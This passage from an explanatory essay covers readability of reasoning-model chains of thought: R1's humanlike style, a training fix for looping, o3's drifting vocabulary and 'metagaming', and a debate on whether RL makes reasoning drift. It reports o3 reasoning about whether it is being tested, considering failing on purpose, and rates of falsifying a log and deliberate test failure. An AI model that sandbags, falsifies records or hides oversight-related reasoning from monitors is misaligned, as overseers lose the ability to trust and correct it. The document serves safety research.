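The cold start also affected how trustworthy the reasoning looks. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. So a line such as "Hmm, let me check that" in R1's reasoning is weaker evidence of real doubt than it would be in a model not trained to write that way.

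### Teaching a model not to repeat its failures

Pipis and colleagues provide the clearest controlled evidence that better data can correct a fault. The evidence is the training fix mentioned earlier for the star graph with five equally likely branches, where greedy decoding turned the model's slight preference for some branches into a loop.

In the changed walks, once the teacher has tried a branch, it lowers that branch's probability by 0.1 and divides the difference equally among the untried branches:

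| Branches already tried | Probability of each tried branch | Probability of each untried branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The margin works because it's larger than the model's errors. The original model's probabilities were off by around 0.05. With errors of that size, a branch that had failed once would have a probability of at most 0.15, and an untried one at least 0.175, so greedy decoding would always choose an untried branch.

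The results under greedy decoding were:

| | Original walks | Walks with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walks that reach the goal | 44.4% | 100% |
| Average visits to the most-visited branch | 11.84 | 1 |
| Same first choice at consecutive visits to the root | 80.5% | 0% |
| Same second choice at consecutive visits to the root | 60.3% | 24.0% |

The last row helps explain the original loop. Some of the model's preference for a branch must come from what it learned in training, so changing the walks can remove it. Repeating a branch already in the context can't be the only cause, because the original model's second choice also tended to stay the same, and greedy decoding never takes the second choice.

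The new model needs no decoding aid. Since it never repeats a branch, it should find the goal in three tries on average, compared with five for random choice. With sampling, it occasionally revisits a failed branch, which still has some probability, but it nearly always reaches the goal.

The margin probably wouldn't help on the graph with a hard choice at the root, where the student needs to learn how to choose a branch. On that graph, greedy decoding returns to the start before the student has tried any branch, so the margin never applies.

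For such cases, Pipis and colleagues propose adding brief hints to a teacher's traces at the points that are hard for the student. The student's loss can locate these points. The loss is 0.05 when the student gives the teacher's next step a probability of 95%, and about 2 when the probability is 14%. On the star graph, a hint could list the nodes from the goal back to the root. Each step is an easy lookup, and the last node before the root is the start of the right branch.

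They haven't tested this, and the choice of hints would matter a lot. A high loss may only mean that the teacher picked one of several good wordings. If a hint states the right choice without showing how to work it out, the student may learn to write guesses as confident hints, which would hide the fault instead of fixing it.

Actions and failures are also unusually easy to define in the star graph, because each branch has a label and a wrong end point is unmistakable. In real reasoning, the same failed idea can return in different words, and Pipis and colleagues point out that it's hard to sort possible continuations into distinct actions and estimate the probability of each. Several causes of looping may also act at once. A developer could still apply the principle by choosing traces in which the model tries something new after a failure, but there's no reason to expect the jump from 44%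 to 100% to carry over.

### What happened to o3's vocabulary

OpenAI's o3 complicates the idea that supervised examples make reasoning more readable. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of o3's RL for capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario.

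The drift in words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", described earlier, happened during this part of training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since metagaming also increased in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

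The claim that safety training caused o3's repeated filler, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", comes from Schoen's later comments, although people also cite the original post for it. In the post, Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention "disclaim" and "illusions" as words that sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning, but they don't report when these became more common. Schoen made the comments after OpenAI released a few more traces from before safety training. According to Schoen, long runs of filler were dramatically rarer in those traces, and the safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning itself.

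Safety training seems to have made o3 repeat filler words much more, but it didn't introduce them. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen quotes a trace from before safety training in which o3 considers whether its evaluators want it to fail on purpose. The phrase "overshadow parted illusions" appears in the middle of a fairly intelligible argument.

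It's unclear why. The supervised traces may have contained the filler, for instance if they came from o3 and were filtered for behaviour but not wording. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of the supervised examples from the rest of the safety training. Still, o3 suggests that fine-tuning on reasoning can make it less readable.

Safety training also had very different effects on metagaming in different tests:

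| Test | Metagaming, before / after | Misaligned actions, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% / 2.7% | 95.2% / 0.7% |
| Failing a test on purpose | 23.5% / 54.5% | 1.7% / 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the strong result on the log test means that the model now behaves well for good reasons or that it has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Supervised examples can therefore raise the same doubt as a penalty. The change also may not last. OpenAI saw reasoning about the reward process increase again when it gave safety-trained models more capabilities training.

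Later models have had other problems. GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning contained far more non-Latin script than GPT-5's, about 55 tokens in every 10,000. For a version of GPT-5.2, OpenAI gives a rate even lower than GPT-5's, 0.012%, or about one token in 10,000.

### Does RL make reasoning drift by default?

Schoen has argued about this at length with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist on LessWrong. All three agree that the final o3's reasoning is unusually hard to read and that its long runs of repeated words are probably useless. They disagree about what ordinary RL does to a model's language when nobody intervenes.

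1a3orn thinks that midtraining largely determines the style of a model's reasoning. 1a3orn also thinks that o3's strangest text is a weakness or the result of bugs, and that a better training setup would have produced clearer reasoning and better performance. Most of the odd text that 1a3orn found in open models looked like human shorthand. In a puzzle about animals, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg", though "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Since the shorthand didn't save tokens, the model was probably imitating people's hasty notes rather than inventing an efficient code.

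nostalgebraist puts more weight on initialisation, meaning the state of the model when RL begins. On this view, the pressure to solve problems doesn't determine whether reasoning is readable, so small details of the setup can push it either way. Many models from other developers write far more clearly than o3, and some of them are more capable. If o3's style were the default, nostalgebraist would expect some other developer to have ended up with it by following a simple recipe.

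Schoen thinks that RL on outcomes makes the meanings of words drift by default. The result needn't be a new language, and Schoen compares it to personal notes whose shorthand has changed over the years until nobody else can read them. When a model reasons in clean, friendly English, Schoen suspects that the developer has put pressure on the reasoning, directly or by accident, and thinks that attributing the clean English to good initialisation excuses developers too readily. Schoen also expects that easy remedies exist, but doesn't know how they would affect faithfulness.

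The change in "watchers" is hard for 1a3orn and nostalgebraist to dismiss, since it happened gradually during RL and before safety training. 1a3orn replies that a model may well attach special meanings to a few words, but that new jargon is far from a new language. That is true, but a monitor that doesn't know the jargon can still miss something important. R1-Zero is also a problem for the theory, because a simple recipe produced reasoning that its developer found hard to read. And if the theory needs a separate training fault to explain each new oddity, such as GPT-5.3-Codex's foreign words, it predicts very little.

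Schoen's view has trouble explaining why so many different models are readable. Hidden pressure on their reasoning could be the cause, but nostalgebraist objects that this makes the view almost impossible to refute, since strange reasoning counts as evidence for it while clean reasoning is attributed to the hidden pressure. nostalgebraist also finds R1-Zero much easier to read than o3, although both had a great deal of RL. The safety training is also hard to square with Schoen's view, because it put direct pressure on o3's reasoning and, by Schoen's own account, the text got worse.

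Sullivan and Koller offer a way to partly reconcile these views. If drift arises mainly when RL teaches something new, Schoen is right about the cause, but models trained on tasks within reach of their base model could stay readable without any hidden pressure. For now, the evidence favours Schoen's narrow claim that RL can shift the meanings of words and nostalgebraist's claim that o3's extreme style isn't inevitable.

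### Traces that pass from one model to the next

Both views are hard to test because models learn from the reasoning of earlier models, so a model's style may not show what its latest round of RL did. A readable model may have inherited its style from one whose developer penalised bad text, and a model with strange reasoning may have inherited the fault from an earlier one.

Claude models are an example because Anthropic trains new ones partly on transcripts from older ones, and some of those older models were trained with direct pressure on their reasoning. nostalgebraist sees the lasting clarity of the models' reasoning as evidence that a good start protects a model during RL. Schoen attributes it to the old pressure, along with Anthropic's more recent accidents. Both could be right, since a penalty on one generation can influence the prior of the next. A developer could then truthfully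 report that it didn't penalise the latest model's reasoning, even though an earlier penalty had shaped it.

1a3orn suspects that something similar happened at OpenAI, and that the GPT-5 models write some of o3's odd words because they learned from its traces. If so, these models don't count as separate evidence that RL causes drift. Filtering the traces might not have helped much if nearly every o3 trace contained some strange wording. But learning from older models' traces doesn't explain the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex well, because GPT-5 and the GPT-5.2 version wrote so few of them.

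Even R1-Zero's base model may have picked up some of its habits from other models. DeepSeek didn't deliberately include synthetic data in the pretraining data, but some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

A fair test would start from one base model with a known training history. The developer would fine-tune one copy on clean traces and another on unfiltered ones, leave a third unchanged, and give all three the same RL with no reward for the style of the reasoning. If initialisation determines whether reasoning stays readable, the copy fine-tuned on clean traces should stay readable. If Schoen is right, the words in that copy's reasoning should begin to change meaning too. Sullivan and Koller's results suggest looking for this first on tasks that the base model can't already do.
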